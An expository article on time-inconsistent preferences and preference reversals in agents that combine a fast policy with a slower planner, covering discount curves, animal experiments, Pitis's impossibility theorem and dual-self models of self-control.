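# Time-inconsistent goal pursuit in AI agents built from fast policies and slower planners

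## Preference reversals, and agents with a fast and a slow part

An agent is time-inconsistent when it makes a plan and later abandons it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Usually, the agent prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, but takes the smaller one once it is close. Economists and psychologists have studied this pattern in people and animals since the 1950s. It also matters for artificial agents, many of which choose using a fast part that reacts to the present situation and a slower part that predicts the results of several courses of action. Such an agent might plan with one part and act with the other.

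### The parts of an agent

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent of this kind. Its state at any moment includes its position, remaining charge and sensor readings. It can take a few actions, such as driving forward, turning, or circling on the spot. Its designers can score the results with a number called the reward, which might be the grams of dust collected. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

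Suppose the vacuum has a crude policy of circling wherever its dust sensor registers a lot of dirt. This is a fast policy, meaning that it goes straight from situation to action without looking ahead. Suppose the vacuum also has a map of the flat and a planner, which predicts the consequences of several courses of action and compares them before the vacuum moves. The planner can estimate how much dust the vacuum would collect and how much charge it would use on each route.

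Now say the map marks some crumbs in the hallway and a much dirtier carpet in the bedroom beyond, and the battery has enough charge to clean only one. The crumbs are the smaller-sooner reward and the carpet is the larger-later one. At the charging dock, the planner picks the bedroom. Halfway down the hall, the dust sensor triggers a handover, in which control shifts from the planner to the fast policy, and the machine uses up its charge on the crumbs.

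The vacuum has certainly dropped its plan. It is harder to say whether it has reversed a preference, because that requires some way of comparing rewards that arrive at different times. "Preference" here implies no feelings. An agent prefers whichever option it would choose, or whichever one it calculates to have the higher value.

### Two discount curves

Most agents give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it. The simplest way to build this in is a discount factor, written γ: a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A reward of size r that is D steps away then has the value

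value = r × γ^D

Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, a reward of 15 three steps away is worth 15 × 0.729, or about 10.9, so the agent would rather wait for it than take 10 now.

Exponential discounting has a special property, which shows up when time passes. Take a small reward S due on date a and a large reward L due on a later date b. On date t, the remaining delays are a − t and b − t, and the ratio of the two values is

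(S × γ^(a−t)) / (L × γ^(b−t)) = (S / L) × γ^(a−b)

The result doesn't depend on the current date t. Both values grow in the same proportion as the dates approach, so whichever reward is worth more at the start stays worth more. An agent like this is time-consistent, meaning that it ranks future actions today the same way it will rank them when the time comes.

Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula:

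value = r / (1 + kD)

Here k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k = 1 and the agent must choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 three steps later. The values are 10 and 15/4 = 3.75, so the agent prefers the sooner reward. Add ten steps to both delays and the values become 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/14 = 1.07. The agent then prefers the later reward, although the rewards and the gap between them are the same. The table compares this agent with one that discounts exponentially.

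| Steps added to both delays | Hyperbolic, k = 1: value of 10 / value of 15 | Exponential, γ = 0.9: value of 10 / value of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 / 3.75 | 10.00 / 10.94 |
| 2 | 3.33 / 2.50 | 8.10 / 8.86 |
| 5 | 1.67 / 1.67 | 5.90 / 6.46 |
| 10 | 0.91 / 1.07 | 3.49 / 3.81 |

The hyperbolic column, read from bottom to top, shows how the agent's preference changes as time passes. When the smaller reward is ten steps away, the agent plans to wait for the 15. The two rewards have equal value to it at five steps, and after that it prefers the 10. A change in the ranking of two dated rewards caused only by the passing of time is called a preference reversal. The exponential agent prefers the 15 in every row.

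The preference reverses because the three extra steps reduce a reward's weight by a larger fraction when they start sooner. If they start now, they cut the weight from 1 to 1/4, a loss of three quarters. If they start ten steps from now, they cut it from 1/11 to 1/14, a loss of only about a fifth. Waiting for 15 instead of taking 10 is worthwhile only if the wait removes less than a third of the weight, so the agent prefers to wait when the choice is ten steps away but not when it is immediate.

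Both formulas are discount curves, which give the weight an agent places on a reward as a function of its delay. *Present-Biased Preferences* (Sarver, 2024) gives a broader hyperbolic family with two parameters, which reduces to 1/(1 + kD) when both equal k. It also covers quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a shortcut popular with economists, in which an immediate reward keeps its full weight while every delayed reward gets an exponential discount and an extra penalty factor β. With β = 1/2 and no other discounting, $100 today beats $110 in four weeks (100 against 55), but $110 in 30 weeks beats $100 in 26 (55 against 50). This shortcut produces a reversal only when the sooner reward becomes immediate. Modeling someone who prefers $100 in one week to $110 in five, but would wait for the $110 if both rewards were half a year further off, requires a curve that keeps flattening, as the hyperbola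 does.

The general result comes from Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and can reconsider the plan at any date. The consumer weights each future date by how far away it is. Strotz proved that the consumer will confirm the old plan every time only if the weights follow an exponential curve. As time passes, the remaining dates get closer and their weights change, and the consumer keeps the plan only if all the weights change by the same factor. In his example, a consumer in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958. If the relative importance of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, the consumer will choose the same division again. Under a curve that isn't exponential, the relative importance generally changes, and the consumer revises the plan.

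The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that this kind of inconsistency makes a person a possible "money pump". A competitor can profit by repeatedly buying something from her when she values it less and selling it back when she values it more.

### The common-delay test

As in the example, we can test for a preference reversal by offering the agent the same pair of rewards, adding a common delay to both, and changing nothing else. If the agent takes the smaller, sooner reward when the delay is short and the larger, later one when it is long, its preferences reverse. Keeping everything else the same is hard, because several other things can look like a reversal.

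Impatience alone can make an agent choose a smaller, sooner reward. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 in three steps, because it values the later reward at only 7.68. If both rewards are delayed by another ten steps, it still prefers the smaller one, by 1.07 to 0.82. The agent may be short-sighted, but it never disagrees with its own earlier plans. A single choice of the smaller, sooner reward is therefore not evidence of time inconsistency, however bad the choice seems.

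New information is harder to exclude. If the vacuum's battery drains faster than the planner predicted, heading for the crumbs may be what the original plan would have included had the prediction been right. Experiments on people often have this problem, because subjects choose once in advance and again later, and they have usually learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that, for a broad class of preferences (those with a single peak), the data from such experiments rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the opposite of the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare, so many published "reversals" count as time inconsistency only under further assumptions.

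Random error can also mislead, and discounting makes this worse by shrinking the difference in value between distant rewards. Suppose the impatient agent with γ = 0.8 makes noisy choices, with probabilities given by a logistic function of the difference in value. It would take the smaller-sooner reward about 91% of the time when that reward is immediate, and about 56% of the time with ten steps added. The agent's underlying ranking is the same in both cases, but an experimenter might report the shift as a partial reversal. In a true reversal, the option chosen more than half the time changes, and the change holds over many repetitions.

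A changed goal is the last thing that can look like a preference reversal. If the owner tells the vacuum to stop cleaning the bedroom, its ranking will flip because the rewards have changed. In a preference reversal, the rewards stay the same and only their distance changes. Strotz drew the same distinction, describing a consumer who drops yesterday's plan without any unexpected change of taste or new knowledge of the future.

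The common-delay test is also valid only for rewards whose value does not depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example was champagne on September 26, which he might value because the day is near or because it is his birthday. Adding a common delay would move the champagne off his birthday. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with preferences about drinking wine on day 10. These preferences fail the test, even though the drinker's preferences about day 10 are the same today as they will be on that day.

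An experimenter can test for a preference reversal by asking about the near pair and the far pair on the same day, or by asking about the far pair and then asking again once it has become the near pair. The same-day version checks a property that economists call stationarity. Sarver relates the two versions by showing that an agent whose preferences are both time-invariant and time-consistent must satisfy stationarity. Preferences are time-invariant if moving the decision and the rewards forward together doesn't change them. So a time-invariant agent that fails the same-day test is time-inconsistent.

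People are often not time-invariant. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments in which at least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those passed the same-day test. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects also passed it, so the same-day test is a poor substitute for waiting when the subjects are people. A program, however, is time-invariant by construction if its parameters are fixed and neither the date nor its own history affects its choices. An experimenter can also restart it from the same state as many times as necessary.

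### Evidence from pigeons

Strotz relied on theory and everyday observation, such as people joining Christmas savings clubs despite the low returns. Controlled experiments came later, and the early ones used pigeons. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered birds two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the small reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, one key led to the same two options and the other led to the large reward alone. The pigeons kept the small reward available when T was short, but chose the key that removed it when T was long.

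Precommitment means removing a future option that an agent expects to choose but currently prefers not to. Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, found it in three of ten birds. Most of the pigeons pecked for the small immediate reward on more than 95% of trials, but these three learned to peck a key beforehand that made the small reward unavailable. They left that key alone when it had no such effect, which suggests that they weren't just pecking any key that lit up.

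These results only imply a reversal. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) ran essentially the common-delay test. Six pigeons chose between two seconds of grain after a delay of D seconds and four seconds of grain after D + 4, with D ranging from 0.01 to 12 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the small reward did not bring the next trial sooner. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, and the analysis used only the last ten sessions at each delay, which makes random error an unlikely explanation of the results.

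When the delay D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the small reward. As D grew, all six switched to the large one. When the experimenters returned D to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the small reward on nearly all trials, but the other two kept choosing the large one every time. Something besides the delay had presumably changed for those two over the months. Perhaps they had formed a habit of pecking the key for the large reward.

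The result is good evidence for reversals but weaker evidence for any particular discount curve. If a pigeon values grain in proportion to feeding time and discounts it according to r/(1 + kD), it should switch at 4 − 1/k seconds, which is under four seconds for every k. The reported switches fell somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds, a range too wide to test that prediction.

People behave in much the same way. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that 34 of 36 subjects switched from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as both delays got shorter.

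### Can two parts reverse when neither does alone?

So far, the agent has had a single discount curve, whose shape determines whether its preferences reverse. The vacuum cleaner fits that description less neatly, because its planner might discount exponentially with γ = 0.95 while its fast policy acts as if γ were 0.5. Each part, tested alone, would pass the common-delay test at every delay, but that doesn't establish whether the whole machine would.

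An agent made of time-consistent parts may not be time-consistent itself. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent made up of many small learners that voted on what to do. Each learner was time-consistent because it discounted exponentially, with its own discount factor, but the agent as a whole discounted approximately hyperbolically, the kind of discounting that produces preference reversals.

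But that agent pooled the votes of many similar learners. A fast policy and a planner are only two parts, they choose by different methods, and one may simply hand control to the other. Economists have built roughly similar dual-system models of human self-control. The behavior is harder to model if the planner can predict the handover and plan around it. For an artificial agent, the most direct check is to run the common-delay test on the planner alone, on the fast policy alone, and on the two together. If only the combination fails, the reversal comes from how the designers joined the parts.

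## Why two consistent discounters can form one inconsistent agent

The simplest way to combine a fast policy and a planner is to have each assign a value to every option, then add the two values. An agent built this way can reverse its preferences even though neither part would do so alone.

### Adding two discount curves

Suppose a fast policy acts as if it discounted exponentially with γ = 0.5, a planner discounts with γ = 0.95, and each gets a weight of one half. The agent can take a reward of 10 or wait three more steps for a reward of 15. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not published experimental results.

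On its own, the fast policy always takes the 10, because waiting three steps multiplies the value of the 15 by 0.5³ = 0.125, leaving 1.88. The planner values the delayed 15 at 12.86, so on its own it always waits. Adding the same delay to both rewards changes neither choice, because each part discounts exponentially.

The combined agent gives a reward of size r that is t steps away the value

value = r × (½ × 0.5^t + ½ × 0.95^t)

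If the 10 is available immediately, the agent takes it, because it values the 15 at only 7.37. When the 10 is five steps away, the agent values it at 4.03 and the 15 at 5.00, so it prefers to wait for the 15. The preference reverses as the 10 goes from two steps away to one.

| Steps added to both delays | Fast policy: extra value of the 10 | Planner: extra value of the 15 | Combined: value of 10 / value of 15 |
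|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.13 | 2.86 | 10.00 / 7.37 |
| 1 | 4.06 | 2.72 | 7.25 / 6.58 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 2.58 | 5.76 / 6.04 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.21 | 4.03 / 5.00 |

The middle columns show why the agent's preference reverses. With no added delay, the fast policy values the 10 above the 15 by 8.13, and the planner values the 15 above the 10 by 2.86, so the sum favors the 10. Each added step halves the fast policy's margin but reduces the planner's by only 5%. After two steps the planner's margin is larger, so the sum favors the 15, although neither part has changed its ranking.

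Giving the fast policy less weight doesn't solve the problem. If the fast policy has less than about 26% of the weight, the agent chooses the 15 over the 10 at every delay. But if the larger reward is 12 instead of 15, an agent that gives its fast policy only 10% of the weight still reverses its preference. It takes the 10 when that reward is immediate, but waits for the 12 when both rewards are at least two steps further off.

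Designers can also combine the two parts without a weighted sum. The vacuum cleaner in the hallway switched from its planner to its fast policy, and some models of human self-control apply a penalty, called a control cost, when the planner overrides the fast policy. An agent that uses the weighted sum still abandons its plan, even though it never switches between the parts and each part's influence over the rules stays constant.

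### From many exponentials to a hyperbola

The two-part curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The first step of delay removes 27.5% of a reward's weight. By five steps, the fast policy contributes only about 4% of what remains, and each further step removes between 5% and 7%. Reversals therefore happen only when at least one of the rewards is fairly close.

This shape resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which further penalizes any reward that isn't immediate. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) found that a curve with separate short-term and long-term components best fitted their rats' choices, both in foraging and in choosing between sooner and later rewards. A single system could discount along the same curve, so this isn't evidence that rats have two decision systems.

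With more components, the curve gets smoother. Take a large number of exponential discounters whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average weight for a reward t steps away is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1, so the average behaves exactly like the hyperbolic agent in the earlier table. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) derives the same curve for a society whose members differ only in patience.

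The average becomes more patient as rewards get more distant because impatient discounters give distant rewards almost no weight. Discounters with γ above 0.9 make up a tenth of the group and supply a tenth of the weight on an immediate reward, but they supply about 69% of the weight on a reward ten steps away.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built this average into an agent that learns. Each of its small learners keeps its own estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. When the agent moves to a new state, each learner multiplies its estimate for that state by its own discount factor γ, adds the reward received, and moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way toward the sum. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. To choose an action, the agent pools the values from all the learners.

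The pooling takes into account how strongly each learner prefers an action, which a majority vote would not. A learner prefers the 15 three steps later only if γ³ is more than 10/15, that is, if γ is above 0.874, whatever the common delay. With evenly spread discount factors, about 13% of the learners would therefore vote to wait and 87% would vote for the 10 at every delay, so a majority vote would never reverse on this pair.

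Majority votes have a different problem once each option pays out on several dates. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members, whose discount factors are 0, ½ and 1. In round numbers, the options and their values are:

| Rewards on three successive dates | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = ½ | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
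| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three members prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so the group has no stable ranking even before any time passes.

To find out which curve their agent followed, Kurth-Nelson and Redish used a procedure from animal research. They fixed two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and the delay D₁ before the first. They then varied the delay D₂ before the second until the agent chose each option equally often. For an exponential discounter, D₂ is D₁ plus a constant, so plotting one against the other gives a line with slope 1. For a hyperbolic discounter, setting the two values equal gives

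D₂ = (r₂/r₁) × D₁ + (r₂/r₁ − 1)/k

and the slope is the ratio of the rewards. The simulated agent's slopes matched that ratio.

The result depends on each learner having its own value estimates. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a single ten-step wait with a chain of ten one-step states. When all the learners shared one set of estimates, the agent still discounted hyperbolically over the single wait. Over the chain, however, it discounted exponentially, because each step multiplied the shared value by the average discount factor of ½. Ten steps left about 0.001 of a reward's value instead of the hyperbolic 1/11. A single learner that applied the hyperbolic formula at every step also discounted exponentially over the chain.

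If a fast policy with a discount factor of 0.5 and a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 contributed equally to one shared set of values, the agent would discount each step by their average, 0.725, and would be time-consistent. So to predict a preference reversal, we need to know at what point the designers combined the two parts, as well as each part's discount factor.

Some evidence suggests that people value rewards the way the parallel model does. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, asked 25 people to choose between an immediate sum and hypothetical payments of $1,000 on three dates. The parallel model discounts each payment separately and adds the results. In a rival model, a single learner discounts hyperbolically step by step, and payments close together raise each other's value. The parallel model generally fitted better, although the answers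 were noisy. But Zarr and colleagues tested a simplified version that discounts each payment along a hyperbola before adding them. A single system could do this and make the same choices as a group of exponential learners, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### The procrastinating agent

The parts of an agent may differ in what they reward as well as in how steeply they discount it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted rewards from both.

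| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best of these plans is to play today and start work tomorrow, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan on the list.

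Compared with working, playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Seen from a day ahead, the gain is only 0.25 and the loss is 0.27, so the agent always prefers to play today and work tomorrow.

This agent is naive, meaning it plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences. An agent that predicted its own procrastination might precommit, for instance by locking away its toys.

The agent's best plan also requires memory. Its situation is the same every day, so a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, prescribes the same thing every day. The agent can follow "play once, then work" only if it remembers whether it has already played.

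### An impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the trouble isn't peculiar to these numbers. He considers parts that are each rational and time-consistent on their own, and looks for a single ranking of plans for the whole agent that meets four conditions:

- Expected utility. The agent's ranking is complete and has no cycles, and the agent values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the underlying axioms, mixing the same third option into two gambles must not change their order, and small changes in probability must not cause jumps in preference.
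- Dynamic consistency. Suppose two plans begin with the same action. The agent prefers one of them today if and only if it will prefer the rest of that plan after taking the action.
- Pareto indifference. If every part is indifferent between two plans, so is the whole agent.
- Unrestricted domain. The method of combining the parts works whatever their preferences are, including when they have different discount factors. Pitis adds that every part must have some influence on the result.

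No ranking meets all of them when there are at least three plans and none is a random mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. It uses two plans that begin with the same action today and differ starting tomorrow. Let Δ₁ be the difference between their values tomorrow according to the agent's first part, and Δ₂ the difference according to its second part.

Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the parts' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. This is a well-known theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Each part discounts tomorrow's difference by its own factor, and today's rewards cancel because the first action is the same. Today, then, the agent sees a difference of

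w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

Alternatively, we can combine the parts first and discount afterward. Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that the whole agent has a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ, for the step from today to tomorrow. The difference it sees today is then

γ_Σ × (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

These must be equal for every pair of plans, including a pair that the first part values equally and the second does not. To construct such a pair, Pitis takes three plans that the two parts rank in opposite orders. He compares the middle plan with a lottery between the top and bottom plans, with the odds set so that the first part is indifferent. The second part generally needs different odds to be indifferent, so it prefers one of the two options. For this pair, Δ₁ = 0 and the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ_Σ. A pair with Δ₂ = 0 likewise gives γ₁ = γ_Σ. The two parts must therefore have the same discount factor,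 which contradicts unrestricted domain.

For the fast policy and planner above, γ_Σ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.95.

### Giving up a premise

One could question any of the four conditions. Without expected utility, the agent would not have to combine its parts in a weighted sum. It could multiply their values, for example, and would then choose consistently between 10 and 15, because each step of delay would shrink both products by the same factor, 0.5 × 0.95.

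But multiplication fails for longer streams of reward. Jackson and Yariv prove an impossibility theorem that doesn't involve gambles or expected utility. They consider groups whose members share a single stream of rewards and discount it exponentially, each with a different discount factor. If the group prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do, its values vary smoothly with the rewards, and its ranking is time-consistent, then the group follows one member's preferences and ignores the rest. So dropping expected utility does little to avoid the problem.

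The expected utility condition has a related weakness. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all parts agree on the probabilities, but a planner with a good model of the world and a fast policy trained on old experience may disagree. Pitis suggests evaluating every part's goals with the whole agent's probabilities, which amounts to correcting the fast policy's beliefs before counting its preferences.

Pareto indifference looks like a weak requirement, but an agent that violates it can act against all of its own parts. Take the agent with a shared set of values and a compromise discount factor of 0.725. Offer it a change of plan that adds 10 to its reward now, subtracts 29 at the next step and adds 20 at the step after that:

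| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| Fast policy, 0.5 | 10 − 14.5 + 5 = +0.50 |
| Planner, 0.95 | 10 − 27.55 + 18.05 = +0.50 |
| Compromise, 0.725 | 10 − 21.03 + 10.51 = −0.51 |

The compromise agent rejects a change that both of its parts favor. The fast policy favors the change because of the immediate gain and the planner because of the later one, but the compromise agent gives too much weight to the loss in between. If the first reward is 9.5 instead of 10, both parts are indifferent to the change and the agent still rejects it, which violates Pareto indifference. The numbers are illustrative, but the construction is Jackson and Yariv's. It needs at least three dates, since they note that averaging the discount factors works when there are only two.

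Whether this inconsistency matters depends on what the parts are for. If a robot's two discount factors belong to the married couple who own it, the robot is clearly at fault when it refuses something they both want. But a designer could reasonably accept the compromise if one of the discount factors belongs to a fast policy that exists only to save computing time, since that policy's preferences may not deserve protection.

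Designers can also avoid the problem by giving up unrestricted domain and making the discount factors equal. Pitis confirms that fixed weights work in that case. Equalizing the factors is often the easiest remedy for an artificial agent, since the same people choose both. It isn't available when the factors come from different users, or when training has made a fast policy more short-sighted than its designers intended.

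Giving up dynamic consistency means accepting reversals. The procrastinating agent does exactly this. It satisfies the other conditions, and it still plays forever.

### Letting the weights change

Pitis avoids the proof's conclusion by questioning its assumption that the weights are the same today and tomorrow, which isn't among the four conditions. Using the same weights is justified only if the agent's preferences about the future don't depend on its history.

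Suppose that they may. The two expressions in the proof then match for every pair of plans if each weight changes after each step according to

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ / γ_Σ

A part's weight thus shrinks in proportion to its own discount factor. In the procrastination example, both weights start at 1, and we set γ_Σ to 1 for simplicity. After the first day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Another day of play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent used these same values when it planned to work, so it works. On the third day the comparison is 0.125 against 0.243, and work's relative advantage keeps growing.

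In this scheme, the reward for an action depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state and action, so it is non-Markovian. An agent could handle this by storing its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis instead adds only one number per part to the state, which records how much that part's weight has shrunk. This makes the reward Markovian again, so ordinary planning methods apply.

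The same method works for the choice between 10 and 15. Five steps in advance, the agent plans to wait for the 15. If γ_Σ is again 1, then by the time the 10 becomes available, the fast policy's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.016 and the planner's from 0.5 to 0.387. The agent compares 4.03 with 5.00, as it did when it made the plan, so it waits.

However, if an experimenter restarts the agent with fresh weights and the 10 already available, it takes the 10. The common-delay test would then suggest a preference reversal, even though the agent never abandons a plan. This can happen because the agent is no longer time-invariant, meaning that its choices depend on how long it has been running as well as on its options.

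A drawback of the scheme is that after ten steps, the fast policy has roughly a six-hundredth of the planner's weight, so the planner effectively controls the agent. That might be fine if the fast policy merely grabs nearby rewards, but it would be a problem if a robot relies on the fast policy to avoid falling down the stairs.

Pitis raises a more general objection to his own solution. A perfectly consistent agent carries out the preferences it had at the first moment forever, even if its users' preferences have changed since. He suggests two compromises. One is to reset the weights every N steps, which in the procrastination example means playing once every N days. The other, "historical discounting," blends the old weights with fresh ones at every step:

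new weight factor = η × (old factor × γᵢ / γ_Σ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

Here η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent keeps to its original plan, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step.

Pitis tries this on a procrastinator that, over ten steps, goes from wanting constant play to valuing only occasional play. With η = 0, it plays for five steps and then settles into playing every ten steps, for a total value of 2.635 by the standards of the first day. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the same routine, for a value of 3.105. The maximum possible is 3.200, from playing once and then working forever. So giving up a little consistency lets the agent respond to its changed tastes while still serving its original goals almost as well as possible.

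None of these schemes determines the value of γ_Σ. If the agent never blends in fresh weights, changing γ_Σ multiplies all its weights by the same factor. This doesn't change how the agent ranks plans from its current situation, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different histories. Under historical discounting, γ_Σ also determines how much the old weights count relative to the fresh ones, so changing it can alter the ranking of plans. Designers could use the largest of the parts' discount factors or make the weights add up to 1. Pitis regards the choice as a question of values that his axioms leave open.

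### Two meanings of time consistency

Jackson and Yariv's subtitle, "The Necessity of Time Inconsistency," seems to rule out Pitis's solution because of how they define time consistency. They count a group as time-consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both start one period later and the same reward is added before each. They also require that the ranking not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. Both conditions concern choices made on a single date. The first is stationarity, which the same-day version of the common-delay test checks.

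Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that stationarity and time consistency are the same only for a group that is also time-invariant. Jackson and Yariv correctly prove that a group with several discount factors can't be stationary, but such a group can still keep to its plans. Millner and Heal show that a group of exponential discounters can do so if each member's weight after τ periods is proportional to its initial weight times γᵢ^τ, where γᵢ is that member's discount factor. Pitis later derived the same rule for artificial agents. If the weights stay fixed or change in any other way, the group will abandon some of its plans.

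The same distinction matters when interpreting Jackson and Yariv's experiment, in which laboratory subjects chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Colored tokens stood for the dates. A member with discount factor γ received one cent for each blue token, γ cents for each red one and γ² for each gray one. A subject might choose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, and then between 105 red and 160 gray. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. But no subject made a plan that they could later revise. As Millner and Heal point out, the results are strong evidence against stationarity, but we can learn little from them about whether these subjects would have kept to a plan.

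Millner and Heal also defend weights that change over time as fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with fixed weights who divided the remaining money at that point would ignore the past and give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Millner and Heal believe most people would find this unjust. They think fixed weights are more realistic where the decision-makers change, as when each generation of a country decides how much oil to extract.

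Like the twins, a fast policy and a planner both remain in place while the agent runs. But the fairness argument depends on Ada having enjoyed the money she spent, and a fast policy may not enjoy anything. For most artificial agents, the case for changing the weights is practical. For example, a vacuum cleaner that sets out for the bedroom but stops at the crumbs has wasted the battery charge it used on the way.

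## Dual-system models of self-control

Two systems can share a choice by adding their values together, but this leaves out the effort of resisting temptation. Economists have modeled this effort as something a patient system must exert to restrain an impatient one. Neuroscientists have instead proposed that the more reliable system takes control.

### The planner and the doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, split a person into a planner, who cares about a whole lifetime, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. In an earlier version, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) argue that Strotz's theory describes a consumer who wants one thing today and another tomorrow, but gives no reason to treat either preference as better. Suppose a man shopping at 3 p.m. wants fish for dinner but knows he will want meat by dinnertime. It isn't obvious that he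 should buy the fish. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the food. It makes sense for him to phone in his order at 3 p.m., because he regards his choices in the restaurant as mistakes. The planner represents a person's judgment that some of his own choices are mistakes.

In the formal model, a person lives for T periods and has one doer for each. The doer in period t decides how much to spend, c_t, and gets a utility Z_t(c_t) that rises with spending. The planner spends nothing and ranks whole lives by a function V(Z₁, …, Z_T) of the doers' utilities. Total spending can't exceed lifetime income. An unrestrained first doer borrows against all future income and spends everything.

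The planner can limit what a doer can do by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing. It can also change what the doer wants, which Shefrin and Thaler represent with a parameter θ that they compare to guilt. A higher θ makes the doer enjoy any given amount of spending less. It also reduces the enjoyment the doer would get from spending a little more, so the doer stops before the money runs out.

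An example with illustrative functions and numbers shows why guilt is an inefficient way to control a doer. Suppose there is 100 to spend over two periods, each period's doer has utility 2√c − θc, and the planner's utility is the sum of the two. The second doer needs no guilt because it can only spend what is left.

| Control over the first doer | Spending in period 1 | Spending in period 2 | Planner's total |
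|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Guilt (θ = 0.22) | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Rule | 50 | 50 | 28.3 |

Guilt gives a better result than no control, but it halves the first doer's enjoyment of the 20 it spends. The rule achieves an even split without this loss.

However, a rule may need outside enforcement, and it works badly when there are legitimate exceptions. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner used to combine a credit-scoring formula with personal interviews, which revealed things the formula missed. The loan officer is just as good at interviewing but doesn't keep the profits, and may be careless or dishonest. The owner might therefore make the officer follow the formula, or allow discretion only when an applicant's score is close to the cutoff. For the vacuum cleaner, a rule might keep the brush switched off until the machine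 reaches the bedroom, which would be a mistake if someone had just spilled flour in the hallway.

### Paying for self-control

The planner-doer model covers only saving and spending, and it is fairly vague about how much restraint reduces utility. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) developed a more general version with a patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves, each living for one period. All the selves get the same utility from what happens in a given period, but each short-run self ignores every period but its own.

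Each period has two phases. First, the long-run self can alter the short-run self's preferences, which lowers utility for both. Then the short-run self takes whichever action it now prefers. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the game's outcome is the same as if a single agent were maximizing utility minus a control cost. In the simplest version, the control cost is ψ times the utility that the short-run self gives up in the current period.

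Fudenberg and Levine illustrate a reversal with a choice between 1 extra unit of consumption and 2 extra units one period later. If the long-run self has a discount factor of γ and the 1 is available now, waiting is worth 2γ − ψ, because the short-run self must give up a unit. The agent waits only if

2γ − ψ ≥ 1

With γ = 0.95, this means ψ can be at most 0.9. But if the agent makes a binding choice one period in advance, neither option affects current consumption. The short-run self is then indifferent, so the control cost is zero and the agent chooses the 2 whatever the value of ψ.

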